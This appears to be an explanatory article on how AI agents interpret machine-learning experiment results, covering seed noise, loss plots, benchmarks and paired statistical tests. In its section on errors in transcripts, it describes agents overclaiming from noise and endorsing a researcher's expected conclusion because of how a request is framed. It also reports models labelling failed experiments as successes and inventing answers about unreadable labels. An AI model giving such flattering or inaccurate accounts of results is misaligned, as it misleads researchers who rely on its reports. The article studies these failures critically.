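# How language models interpret ambiguous results from machine learning experiments

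## What has to be interpreted in a machine learning experiment

In a machine learning experiment, a researcher trains a model under chosen conditions and measures its performance, usually to find out whether some change to the conditions helps. The result is a number or a curve, and it often has several possible explanations. A better score may come from the change, from chance or from a mistake in the code. Researchers increasingly leave it to a language model, the kind of program behind Claude or ChatGPT, to judge which explanation is right. A language model that acts through tools is called an agent, and the agents discussed here write code, launch training and read the output.

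Agents already do much of the experimental work at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and more experiments per experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI later estimated that agents succeed without human help at 79% of the tasks in which they monitor training runs for problems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

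### A run and its log

One small example will serve for the vocabulary. A researcher is training a modest language model. The model consists of a large set of numbers, the weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). At each training step the software feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted that text. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then nudges each of them in the direction that lowers the loss. For language models the loss is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

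L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

A run trains a model once, from start to finish, with one configuration and one seed. The configuration is the data, architecture, optimizer and all other settings except the seed. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

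The researcher judges changes against a baseline configuration, which uses a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay is an optimizer setting that pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each step. The researcher asks an agent to try 0.05. The baseline run ended with a validation loss of 3.280, and the new run ends at 3.276, which is 0.004 lower. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is 3.78%, up from 3.76% for the baseline. Nobody would notice that difference in the model's text, but researchers care about gaps of this size because small gains from separate changes can add up.

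Researchers divide their data into three parts. The optimizer works only on the training set. Researchers compare configurations on a separate validation set, since a model can lower its training loss just by memorising. They keep the test set out of both training and comparison until they have made their choices, because a team that tries fifty configurations on one validation set will pick its winner partly by luck. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches training or model selection, so that the sets are no longer separate and the score is inflated.

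What the agent reads at the end is a text file, along these lines (the numbers are invented):

```
step 4000  train_loss 3.301  grad_norm 0.42  lr 1.2e-04
step 4500  train_loss 3.262  grad_norm 0.39  lr 6.0e-05
step 5000  train_loss 3.274  grad_norm 0.40  lr 0.0e+00
final      val_loss   3.276
```

The column "lr" gives the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the weights at each step, and "grad_norm" gives the overall size of the gradient, which the optimizer uses to work out the direction of the move. The training loss varies by 0.01 to 0.04 from line to line because each line reports the loss on a different batch. A careless reader can easily mistake this variation for the uncertainty of the final validation loss. The log also covers only one run, so it doesn't show where the same configuration would have finished with another seed. The baseline's 3.280 is in another file,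 which may be a week old and may come from a slightly different script.

After an experiment, the agent writes a verdict, a statement of what the experiment showed. The execution record keeps every command the agent ran, every output it received and every note it wrote along the way. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats such a record as a sequence of steps, each made up of an action, the resulting observation and the agent's notes. It scores agents on whether the beliefs in their notes stay faithful to the observations so far. Under its rule, which is a good one for anybody reading a transcript, an agent's notes can propose that lower weight decay helped, but only the output of an executed command can support or refute that claim.

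### Four explanations for a gap of 0.004

The new run may have beaten the baseline because lower weight decay helps, in which case the gap would reappear, on average, in repeated comparisons. The new run may also have had a lucky seed, or the baseline an unlucky one. Another difference between the runs may have caused the gap. For example, the agent may have cut the batch size to fit a smaller graphics card, or a software library may have changed since last week. Or the two models may be equally good and an evaluation bug produced the gap, for instance because a script scored the new model on only half of the validation set.

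These explanations can all be partly true at once, so the gap is really a sum:

0.004 = effect of the setting + seed luck + effect of any second change + evaluation error

The two logs supply the left-hand side and nothing else. To pull the terms apart, the researcher or the agent needs further observations.

| If the gap comes from | Rerun both configurations on several fresh seeds | Compare the full configurations and code of both runs | Rescore both saved models with one independently checked script |
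|---|---|---|---|
| a real effect | gap stays, on average | only weight decay differs | gap stays |
| seed luck | gap shrinks towards zero or changes sign | only weight decay differs | gap stays |
| an unintended second change | gap stays, on average | another difference turns up | gap stays |
| an evaluation bug | gap usually stays | the evaluation code may differ | gap vanishes or changes |

Repeating an experiment with new seeds can show that a result was due to chance, but it reveals little about other causes. A bug or a second change in the script recurs on every seed, so an agent can repeat its comparison five times, get a consistent gap and still be wrong about the cause. If comparing the code reveals another difference, the remedy is to undo it and run again with only weight decay changed. Comparing two configurations takes seconds and rescoring two saved models takes minutes, while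 each new seed requires a whole training run. It makes sense to do the quicker checks first, because launching ten new runs before comparing two files wastes compute.

Seed luck is the explanation to suspect most routinely, because it is present in nearly every comparison. *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, recounts that in 2020 Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, varying only the seed, and got substantially different results. The noise floor is the spread in results when the same configuration is run again with only the seed changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that compared training recipes for some time before measuring its noise floor, assuming without testing that one recipe would return the same score twice. The team then held the data, settings and number of steps fixed, and let the seed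 change only the starting values of the weights being trained and the order of the examples. The model answered the benchmark without any randomness, so any remaining spread came from training. That spread was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects the limited number of test questions. The team had been reporting differences too small for its measurements to resolve.

The noise floor varies between tasks. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where agents train small language models, most standard deviations across three seeds were between one and three points, but one agent's models had a standard deviation of 6.9 points on coding. Their average coding score was 1.2 points below that of the untouched starting model. Because the standard deviation was nearly six times that difference, the lower average is not evidence that the training did harm. The noise floor can differ even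 within one project. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which covers models that operate a computer screen, scores for recognising a finished task were near-perfect on every seed, while scores for picking the right spot on the screen ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 across five seeds of the same update.

In the weight-decay example, the 0.004 difference means little until somebody reruns the baseline with several seeds. If five baseline seeds finish between 3.274 and 3.285, a run at 3.276 is unremarkable. If all five finish within 0.0005 of 3.280, the same run is surprising, and a statistical test can measure how surprising. These reruns are still needed when the old and new configurations share a seed. The two runs start from the same weights and use the data in the same order, but the changed setting soon makes their weights differ, and the final gap may be specific to that seed.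 Some agent software now measures the variation between seeds automatically. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs a fixed baseline across several seeds, then labels any single-seed difference smaller than the measured noise as "within noise".

### Interpretation apart from coding and choosing the question

An agent can write flawless training code but misread the result, or correctly interpret an experiment that was not worth running. Figures on how much research is done by agents tend to combine these abilities. OpenAI uses a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Interpretation is the core of "analyze". It also affects "communicate", because reports repeat the interpretation, and the next "decide" phase, because researchers choose what to do next based on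 what they believe the last experiment showed. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested the ability to propose experiments separately from the ability to implement them. Six models each read recent language-processing papers and proposed small follow-up experiments, 415 in all. Separate agents wrote and ran the code, and three models, two of them from the same six, judged the outcomes. Experiments proposed by GPT-6 Luna, one of the smaller models, were faithful to their plan and valid as often as those proposed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Yet reviewers could draw an answer from the evidence in only 38% of Luna's sound experiments, compared with 74% of Sol's. The same pool of agents implemented both sets, so coding skill is unlikely to explain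 the difference. Many of Luna's experiments ran properly but left their question open, which no skill in interpretation can fix.

Four proposals in the study tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more damage during text generation than random errors of equal size. Three set the threshold for success at a difference of 5 percentage points and met it, while the fourth set it at 8 and fell short. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but an agent that reported only "passed" or "failed" would have given the fourth the opposite verdict from the others.

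Choosing what to do next is another skill, and laboratories test it separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Those percentages do not measure how often Claude interprets a loss difference correctly.

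### Four errors to recognise in a transcript

Overclaiming from noise means asserting an effect when the observed difference is no larger than the noise floor could produce. An example is writing "Reducing weight decay to 0.05 improves validation loss" after one run of each configuration. A sound report of the same result is "The new run ended 0.004 lower; one seed each, so this may be chance". The wording can also add claims that go beyond the result. Shi and colleagues count a belief as staying within the evidence only if it adds no untried setting, general rule, cause or forecast. The agent's two runs of one small model would not support claims that the larger model will benefit too (an untried setting), that small models do better with weak decay (a general rule), that the old value was constraining the weights too much (a cause), or that the gap will widen with longer training (a forecast).

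An agent sides with the researcher's hypothesis when it reaches a verdict that the data do not warrant because of the request's framing, the wording that signals which conclusion the researcher wants or expects. For example, an agent asked to "confirm that lower weight decay helps" answers that the run confirms it, but when asked whether the change did any damage, it calls the same 0.004 difference negligible. A single transcript can only raise the suspicion, for instance when the agent repeats the researcher's phrasing as its own finding or explains away the one observation that points the other way. Proving it requires a second transcript with the same log and the opposite framing.

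Ignoring seed variance is a procedural error that is easier to see in the commands an agent ran than in its write-up. The execution record contains one run per configuration, no repeat of the baseline and no reference to an earlier measurement of the noise floor, and the agent compares the two final numbers as if each were exact. This error is distinct from overclaiming, since an agent can ignore seeds and still be right by accident, or run three seeds, see them disagree and overclaim anyway. Ignoring seeds does not always make a change look better than it is. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* treated a score of 0 out of 14 from a single seed as a limit on what the training could repair, and further seeds overturned that claim. The researchers estimate that, with a spread as wide as the one in that project, a single-run comparison would show a true gain of 7.7 points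 as a loss 33 to 44% of the time.

An agent misdiagnoses unstable training when it names the wrong cause for an anomalous run, or presents one cause as established when the evidence fits several. A run is anomalous when it behaves differently from what the researcher expected given its configuration. The typical case is a loss spike, a sudden jump in training loss during an otherwise steady decline. Suppose the loss in the weight-decay run had jumped from 3.4 to 5.0 at step 3,100. The agent writes that the learning rate was too high, halves it, reruns, sees no spike and reports the cause as confirmed. But a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of a corrupt batch of data, so the smooth rerun fits both explanations. Rerunning at the old learning rate without that batch would have distinguished between them. Someone reviewing a transcript for this error should check whether the agent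 skipped a test of this kind.

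## Giving a model the data: loss curves, plots and raw numbers

Someone asking a model to interpret an experiment can show it a plot of the loss curves or the logged numbers. People mostly look at plots, which training dashboards produce automatically. For a model, the numbers are usually safer, because plotting discards precision that the model can't recover. A plot may still be better for conveying the overall shape of a curve or showing dozens of runs together.

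### What happens to a curve inside an image

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It first cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A component called the vision encoder turns the colours in each patch into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list using the others, so that a patch containing part of a line also carries some information about the rest of it. Another layer converts the lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model works from these lists rather than the pixels, and they may not preserve the exact height of a thin line.

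Suppose a plot is 600 pixels high and covers losses from 2 to 11, a common range when the plot includes the start of training. Each pixel covers 9/600 = 0.015 in loss, so two runs that differ by 0.02 are about 1.3 pixels apart. Plotted lines are often two pixels thick, so these two would partly overlap, with one drawn over the other. A 16-pixel patch spans 0.24 in loss, twelve times the gap. The image is too coarse to show which run did better. The 0.004 gap in the weight-decay example would be about a quarter of a pixel.

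Redrawing the plot to cover only 3.2 to 3.4 would stretch the 0.02 gap to 60 pixels and the 0.004 gap to 12. Both gaps would then be visible, but a gap looks just as large whether or not it exceeds the noise floor. Whoever redraws the plot already has the numbers and could give the model those instead.

Models often misread values on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Researchers usually use such an axis to plot a learning-rate sweep, a series of runs that differ only in learning rate. The point halfway between 0.0001 and 0.001 on this axis is about 0.00032. A model that treats the axis as linear will read it as 0.00055 and may recommend a learning rate that nobody tried.

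Smoothing removes information before the image even exists. Dashboards commonly replace the loss x at step t with a running average s:

s(t) = β · s(t−1) + (1 − β) · x(t)

The setting β lies between 0 and 1, and higher values give a smoother line. Suppose the loss jumps from 3.4 to 5.0 for a single step. With β = 0.99, the smoothed value becomes 0.99 × 3.4 + 0.01 × 5.0 = 3.416. On the 600-pixel plot, the true spike would be 107 pixels tall and the smoothed one about one pixel. Even if the loss stayed at 5.0 for ten steps, the smoothed line would rise by only 0.15, or ten pixels.

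The running average also lags behind a falling loss by β/(1 − β) steps, which is 99 steps here. If the loss is falling by 0.04 every 500 steps, the smoothed curve sits about 0.008 too high. This error cancels when both runs use the same smoothing and their losses are falling at the same rate. But if an agent compares a smoothed curve with a raw one, the lag alone creates a gap twice as large as the 0.004 in dispute.

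A spike can also be missing from the raw numbers. The weight-decay log prints a line every 500 steps, so a brief jump at step 3,100 would not appear in it.

### Reading a value

Few tests show current models a plotted training curve and grade their reading of it. The best evidence on how well models read values from plots comes from biology. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on figures from preprints with published underlying data, asking for single values such as the height of a bar. The correct answers were recomputed from that data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 87.5% of its answers within 5% of the true value and 73.8% within 2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.1% and 60.2%.

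Those tolerances are loose for comparing losses. At a loss of 3.28, an answer could be off by 2%, or 0.066, and still count as correct under the stricter rule. That error is sixteen times the weight-decay gap. Only 86 of the 1,119 questions concerned line plots, and the selection favoured large, uncrowded marks, so a crowded loss plot may well be harder to read.

The errors Zhang and colleagues describe would matter for training plots. Models often gave the value of the nearest labelled tick. For example, one bar reached 4.99 on an axis whose last label was 4, and eight of the sixteen models answered 4. On a logarithmic axis, one model read a point at 252.59 as 300, which is a small error in position but a 19% error in value.

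The same study also compared figures with tables directly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answered 500 questions using the Claude Sonnet 5 model, once with the paper's figures and once with its source tables:

| Evidence beside the paper's text | Within 5% of the true value | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.41 | 139 s |
| Source tables | 97.4% | $0.11 | 51 s |
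| Both | 98.2% | $0.12 | 51 s |

When the agent had only figures, it cropped and enlarged the panel and usually measured pixel positions with code. The median error among its acceptable answers was still 0.39%, which would be 0.013 on a loss of 3.28. With tables, the median error was 0.001%. When the agent had both, it opened the table for 492 questions and a figure for 20.

In 2025, models were clearly weak at reading a position against a scale. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) presents MeasureBench, a test with 2,442 images of instruments such as gauges, rulers and clocks. On the photographs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eighteen models, named the right unit 96.2% of the time but gave an acceptable value only 30.7% of the time. Letting models reason longer before answering barely helped. Those models are now old, and a photographed dial has glare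 and tilt that a plot lacks, so the 30.7% is a poor guide to how well a current model reads a loss curve. The pattern probably does apply to plots: a model can describe the axes and units perfectly and still misread the position of the line, and a longer explanation does not make its number more trustworthy.

A model given numbers as text doesn't have to read positions off a plot, but it can still get the arithmetic wrong. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models describe short series of real-world data, such as sales and air quality. When QwenVL, an older open model, stated a series' average, it was within 5% of the true value about half the time, compared with 98.5% of the time when it could write and run code. Current models are better at arithmetic, but an agent that trains models can run code, so it has no reason to estimate an average.

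### Comparing curves

Comparing two curves can be easier than reading either, since the model only has to identify which is higher. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 figures from scientific preprints, 99 of them line plots. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.6% of the comparison questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 77.9%, while none of the other six models passed 50%. On questions about patterns, such as trends, Gemini scored 70.0% and GPT-5.2 72.0%. Models would probably score lower on everyday plots, such as a monitoring plot with forty overlapping runs, because researchers usually design published figures to make the main difference visible.

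A comparison also depends on matching each line to its name. When the models described figures freely, their most common error was attaching the wrong label. In a loss plot, swapping two legend entries reverses the result of the comparison. Oamen and colleagues also blurred labels that could not be inferred from the rest of the figure and asked the models about them. GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered in 71% of cases that it could not tell. A confident answer about a crowded legend is therefore weak evidence that the model could read it.

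Models may also overlook the marks that show uncertainty. *Evaluating Compliance with Visualization Guidelines in Diagrams for Scientific Publications* (2025) compared open models' line counts for 300 scientific diagrams with human counts and found that the models often ignored confidence lines. If a researcher draws the spread across seeds as a band around each curve, a model that ignores the band misses the part of the plot that shows whether the gap between the curves is larger than the noise.

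*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a rare direct test on training runs, and it supplies the curves as numbers. It uses 682 real runs, many of them from sweeps over learning rate, batch size or model size. In one task, a model received two curves from the same sweep and the two settings, and had to match each curve to its setting. Three of nine models did no better than chance, but the five strongest were right more than 80% of the time.

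In another test, the runs differed by a code change that took effect only later in training, so the early curves could not show which run would do better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, while picking whichever run was ahead got 46% right. This is a good reason to include the configuration and code with the data. Once the experiment is over, however, a model that can guess the likely winner from the description may report that guess even where the curves show a different result.

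### Drawing a diagnosis

A diagnosis asks for more than a value or a ranking, because the model has to decide whether an experiment went well, what went wrong and what to change. QCalEval, a test from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QCalEval*, measures these steps separately on plots from quantum computing. Engineers tune a quantum computer by running small experiments and inspecting the resulting plots, much as a machine learning researcher inspects loss curves. The test has 243 samples, and each prompt explains what a successful result looks like. Three of the eighteen models scored as follows, out of 100:

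| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plot | 88.5 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a fitted curve can be trusted | 84.4 | 76.1 | 54.7 |
| Extract physical parameters | 71.5 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| Classify the outcome | 57.2 | 49.0 | 52.7 |
| Diagnose the experiment | 71.2 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Diagnose it after seeing labelled examples | 89.8 | 89.4 | 81.4 |

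The models described the plots well but were much worse at interpreting them. Across all models, 60.7% of the experiments with poorly chosen settings were labelled as expected behaviour, and in 85% of the wrong diagnoses, the model called a failed experiment a success.

The scores do not transfer to machine learning, since models' training data probably contains far more discussion of loss curves than of qubits, and newer models have since appeared. The lean towards success matters more, because Cao and colleagues found that models struggled most where a failure resembled a success, and machine learning has many such failures. For example, a run with a learning rate somewhat too low still produces a smooth, falling loss curve.

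Adding example plots from earlier experiments, each labelled by an expert, raised the diagnosis scores of all seven closed models in the test by between 15 and 30 points. Several open models got worse when they received many images at once, and the small Qwen3.5-9B lost 18 points. A researcher can try using labelled examples by supplying a few past runs with known outcomes. Zhao and colleagues found a similar benefit with numerical data, where including related runs in the prompt cut models' errors in forecasting loss curves by 39%.

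Forecasting was the main task in that study. A model received the first 20% of a run as ten averages, plus the configuration, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest. The researchers scored it by

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ error from repeating the last value)

so that 0 means no better than assuming the curve stays flat, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On loss curves GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that knew nothing about the experiment. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs, the best language model reached 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.31 on sparsely logged runs from the public. No method could reliably pick out in advance the runs that would fail. A model's assurance that a young run looks healthy therefore deserves little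 weight.

### When to use an image and when to use numbers

The argument for giving a model images is that they show the shape of the data, but there is little evidence that this helps. *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o was far better at identifying the type of function behind a series from a plot than from the same numbers as text. But Zhou and colleagues found that when models also had the numbers, removing the plot hardly changed most models' descriptions.

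The test closest to ordinary practice is in *LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Amazon to tune reinforcement learning. Its agents read text summaries of each run alongside plots. Every 15 minutes, one agent looks at a plot of the current run overlaid on the best earlier one and decides whether to stop the current run. Without the plots, final accuracy was almost unchanged (82.4% against 82.2%), but the search was only 0.6 times as compute-efficient. The researchers think the overlaid plots helped the agent recognise a losing run sooner. They tested this on only one task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Text can be enough for simple decisions. In *Interactive Training* (2025), for example, an agent corrected a learning rate that was too high using only log summaries.

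Images also use fewer tokens than text when there are many runs. Fifty runs of 5,000 steps contain 250,000 loss values, which would take up most of a million tokens as text, while one plot of all fifty usually takes a few thousand at most. The plot can show that three runs diverged and the rest stayed close together, but the model can't use it to rank the runs that stayed close.

For ranking, and for any claim about a particular value or step, the agent should compute a summary from the full log and read that. Here is one for the weight-decay example, with a one-step spike in the second run (the numbers are invented):

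```
weight_decay  final_val_loss  largest_one_step_rise  at_step
0.10          3.280           0.06                   1210
0.05          3.276           1.60                   3100
```

The table uses fewer tokens than any plot, preserves the 0.004 gap, and shows a spike that smoothing would have shrunk to a single pixel. But it contains only what somebody thought to compute. Its columns would not show a slow drift or a long plateau, though a quick look at the unsmoothed curve might.

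Which measurements a model receives may matter more than whether it receives them as text or images. When Fang and colleagues gave their agents only the reward, without the other diagnostic measurements, average test accuracy fell from 61.5% to 49.5%. This was a much larger drop than removing the plots had caused, although the two comparisons used different versions of the training software.

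## Deciding whether one training run really beat another

Suppose a run with lower weight decay beats the baseline by 0.004. To find out whether that lead would reappear, the researcher or agent first reruns the baseline with different seeds to measure how much its score varies by chance, then uses that variation to decide how many seeds the comparison needs. They train both configurations on those seeds, test the difference, and correct for the number of variants they tried. Choosing the number of seeds before comparing the scores keeps them from adding runs until the difference looks convincing.

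### Measuring the noise floor

The usual measure is the sample standard deviation of the final score across K runs of one configuration:

s = √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (K − 1) ]

Here xᵢ is the score of run i and x̄ is the average. Suppose the researcher trains the baseline on three new seeds and gets validation losses of 3.281, 3.276 and 3.284. The average is 3.2803 and s is 0.0040, so the disputed gap is about as large as the typical distance between a run and the average.

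Published figures for language models are of the same order. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) gives a noise floor for a tiny model with 5.5 million parameters (weights). The run reported earlier was the worst of the five, so the earlier claims had been too modest. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, repeated the training of a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) covers a 300-million-parameter model with only 200 million tokens of data, and separates the two things a seed usually fixes.

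| Source | Parameters | What changed between runs | Runs | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5 million | initial weights | 5 | 0.0033 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million | initial weights and data order | 5 | 0.0027 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | initial weights and data order | 5 | 0.0082 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | initial weights only | 5 | 0.0076 |
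| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | data order only | 5 | 0.0072 |

A gap of 0.004 is 1.5 standard deviations for the 50-million-parameter model but only 0.5 for the largest, which may be noisier because it had so little data. A noise floor measured in another project is therefore a poor guide. Even within one project, Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much variation between seeds at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes. If the variant raises the learning rate, the baseline's noise floor may be too low for it, so the variant needs its own repeat runs.

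Each metric also needs its own noise floor. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a team taught models to reason in Greek. Three seeds of one configuration differed by 7.7 points in accuracy, but the median length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and the reasoning was in Greek every time. The team could therefore trust its single-run findings about language much more than those about accuracy. The three runs overturned five conclusions the team had already written down.

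Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured one. With five runs, the interval is 0.60 to 2.9 times the measured value, and with ten it is 0.69 to 1.8 times. For the Greek model, the measured value was 4.4 points and the interval was 2.3 to 27.7. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests a pilot of about ten seeds.

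### Separating training noise from evaluation noise

Training with another seed produces a different model, which may score differently. Evaluating the same model again can also change the score, because the evaluation uses a limited set of questions or samples the model's answers at random. Training with more seeds reduces both kinds of noise, while more evaluation reduces only the second. Evaluation usually takes far less compute than training, so it helps to know which kind of noise is larger.

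Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured them separately in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds used in reinforcement learning. The task was to find and pick up a red ball while seeing only part of the map. He trained two kinds of network on 30 seeds each, one with memory and one without, and tested every finished network on the same 64 maps. He then replayed each network three more times on every map, changing only the random numbers that picked its actions. The variance of a network type's average score is

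Var(average) = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed×map)/(S·M) + σ²(noise)/(S·M·R) [+ σ²(map)/M]

where S is the number of seeds, M the number of maps and R the number of evaluations of each network. The term σ²(seed) covers lasting differences between networks from different seeds. The term σ²(seed×map) arises because a given seed's network finds some maps easier than the others do, and σ²(noise) is the variation when the same network replays the same map. The term in brackets reflects how hard the chosen maps happen to be. It cancels when both networks face the same maps, but matters for any claim about new ones.

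In the formula, raising R shrinks only the noise term, whereas raising S shrinks everything outside the brackets. Evaluation noise made up 25% of the variance between seeds in the gap in final success rate, so replaying the saved networks helped little. But it made up 76% of the variance in a yes/no label that recorded whether a network had "acquired" the task by passing a threshold twice in a row, and replaying changed that label for 8 of the 30 networks with memory.

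| Seeds needed to detect a true gap of | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points, three evaluations per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 3 | 11 | 43 | 36 |
| Share of seeds that acquired the task | 24 | 93 | 369 | 183 |

The figures come from one small task and don't transfer to language models, but thresholds cause the same problem there. An agent that labels each run "converged" or "failed to converge" discards most of the information in the score, and chance can change the label of a run near the threshold.

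The evaluation set usually adds less noise to validation loss than the training seed does. Ajroldi and colleagues used 204,800 text sequences for validation, and the limited size of that set contributed a standard deviation of 0.0006, compared with 0.0027 from the seed. The evaluation set therefore accounted for about 5% of the total variance.

Benchmarks with fewer questions are noisier. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the sampling error from the choice of questions was ±3.4 points on 1,000 questions, while the three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The study describes training variance as "roughly twice" as large, but that figure compares spreads. Variance is the square of spread, so the ratio of variances would be about four. Both ratios are approximate because they rest on three seeds. The ratio also differs between projects, and *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized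 Nepali* (2026) found the two sources of noise about equal.

That Nepali study also shows why the distinction matters for a statistical test. When the researchers compared models question by question, they could separate some of them on chrF++, a measure of overlap with a reference text, but they could separate none when they treated each seed as one observation. Both analyses can be right because they test different claims. Many test questions can show that one saved model is better than another, which is enough for choosing between them. Claiming that a configuration is better requires knowing how other seeds would turn out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 training seeds. An agent that treats the questions as independent runs in a test will get a p-value far too small for a claim about the configuration.

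### Choosing the number of seeds

The number of seeds depends on the noise and on the smallest effect worth detecting. Call the standard deviation between runs σ and the effect δ. With n runs of each configuration, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

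n per configuration = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² = 15.7 · σ²/δ²

Detecting an effect of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs of each configuration. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so half a standard deviation takes about 63 of each. In the weight-decay example, σ and δ are both about 0.004, so the researcher needs roughly 16 runs of each configuration for a good chance of detecting the difference without pairing the runs by seed. With three runs of each, the rule gives 80% power only for effects above 2.3 standard deviations, and the true threshold is higher because the rule assumes that σ is known exactly.

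The value of δ should be the smallest improvement that would change what the researcher does next. Using the gap from the first run instead is risky, because a gap that attracted attention is probably larger than the true effect.

The number of runs needed for a reliable comparison quickly becomes impractical. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimated that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per configuration for its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. The team had the resources for neither. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, coding agents improved a model that predicts flight delays, and each agent worked on the same task 52 times with each of two language models. The differences between agents were so small relative to the noise that detecting them would take 39 to 113 runs each. Comparisons based on three runs ranked the weaker combination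 of agent and model higher 28 to 44% of the time.

Too few seeds can also hide a real effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) describes a five-seed test that found no significant difference between a new training method and the alternatives in one noisy environment. The researchers then simulated the test, assuming that the alternatives' worst results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's. The simulated test detected the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When they ran fifteen seeds, the new method beat every alternative with p below 0.002. A non-significant result from a few seeds therefore does not support an agent's claim that a change has no effect.

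### Testing the difference, with and without pairs

Suppose the researcher can afford only three seeds after all, and trains the variant on the same ones as the baseline:

| | Baseline loss | Loss with lower weight decay | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 3.281 | 3.277 | 0.004 |
| Seed B | 3.276 | 3.272 | 0.004 |
| Seed C | 3.284 | 3.281 | 0.003 |
| Average | 3.2803 | 3.2767 | 0.0037 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0040 | 0.0045 | 0.0006 |

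Welch's test treats the six runs as unrelated. It divides the difference between the averages by a standard error that combines the spread of both columns:

t = 0.00367 / √(0.0040²/3 + 0.0045²/3) ≈ 1.05

The p-value is about 0.35, which means that if the two configurations were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear in about 35% of such experiments.

The paired test uses only the last column, and divides the average improvement by its own standard error:

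t = 0.00367 / (0.00058/√3) = 11

Now p is about 0.008. The improvement is the same in both calculations, but the noise is smaller in this one. Seed B gave a low loss with both configurations, and seed C gave a high one with both. Welch's test includes that variation between seeds in the noise, and subtracting within each seed removes it.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) states that, in general, the variance of the paired estimate equals that of the unpaired one minus (2/n) times the covariance between the two configurations' scores, where n is the number of pairs. If the two sets of scores have similar spread and their correlation across seeds is ρ, then n paired runs give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ) unpaired ones. A correlation of 0.5 therefore makes each paired run as informative as two unpaired runs, a correlation of zero gives no benefit, and a negative correlation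 makes pairing worse than using separate seeds. In the weight-decay table, ρ is 0.997.

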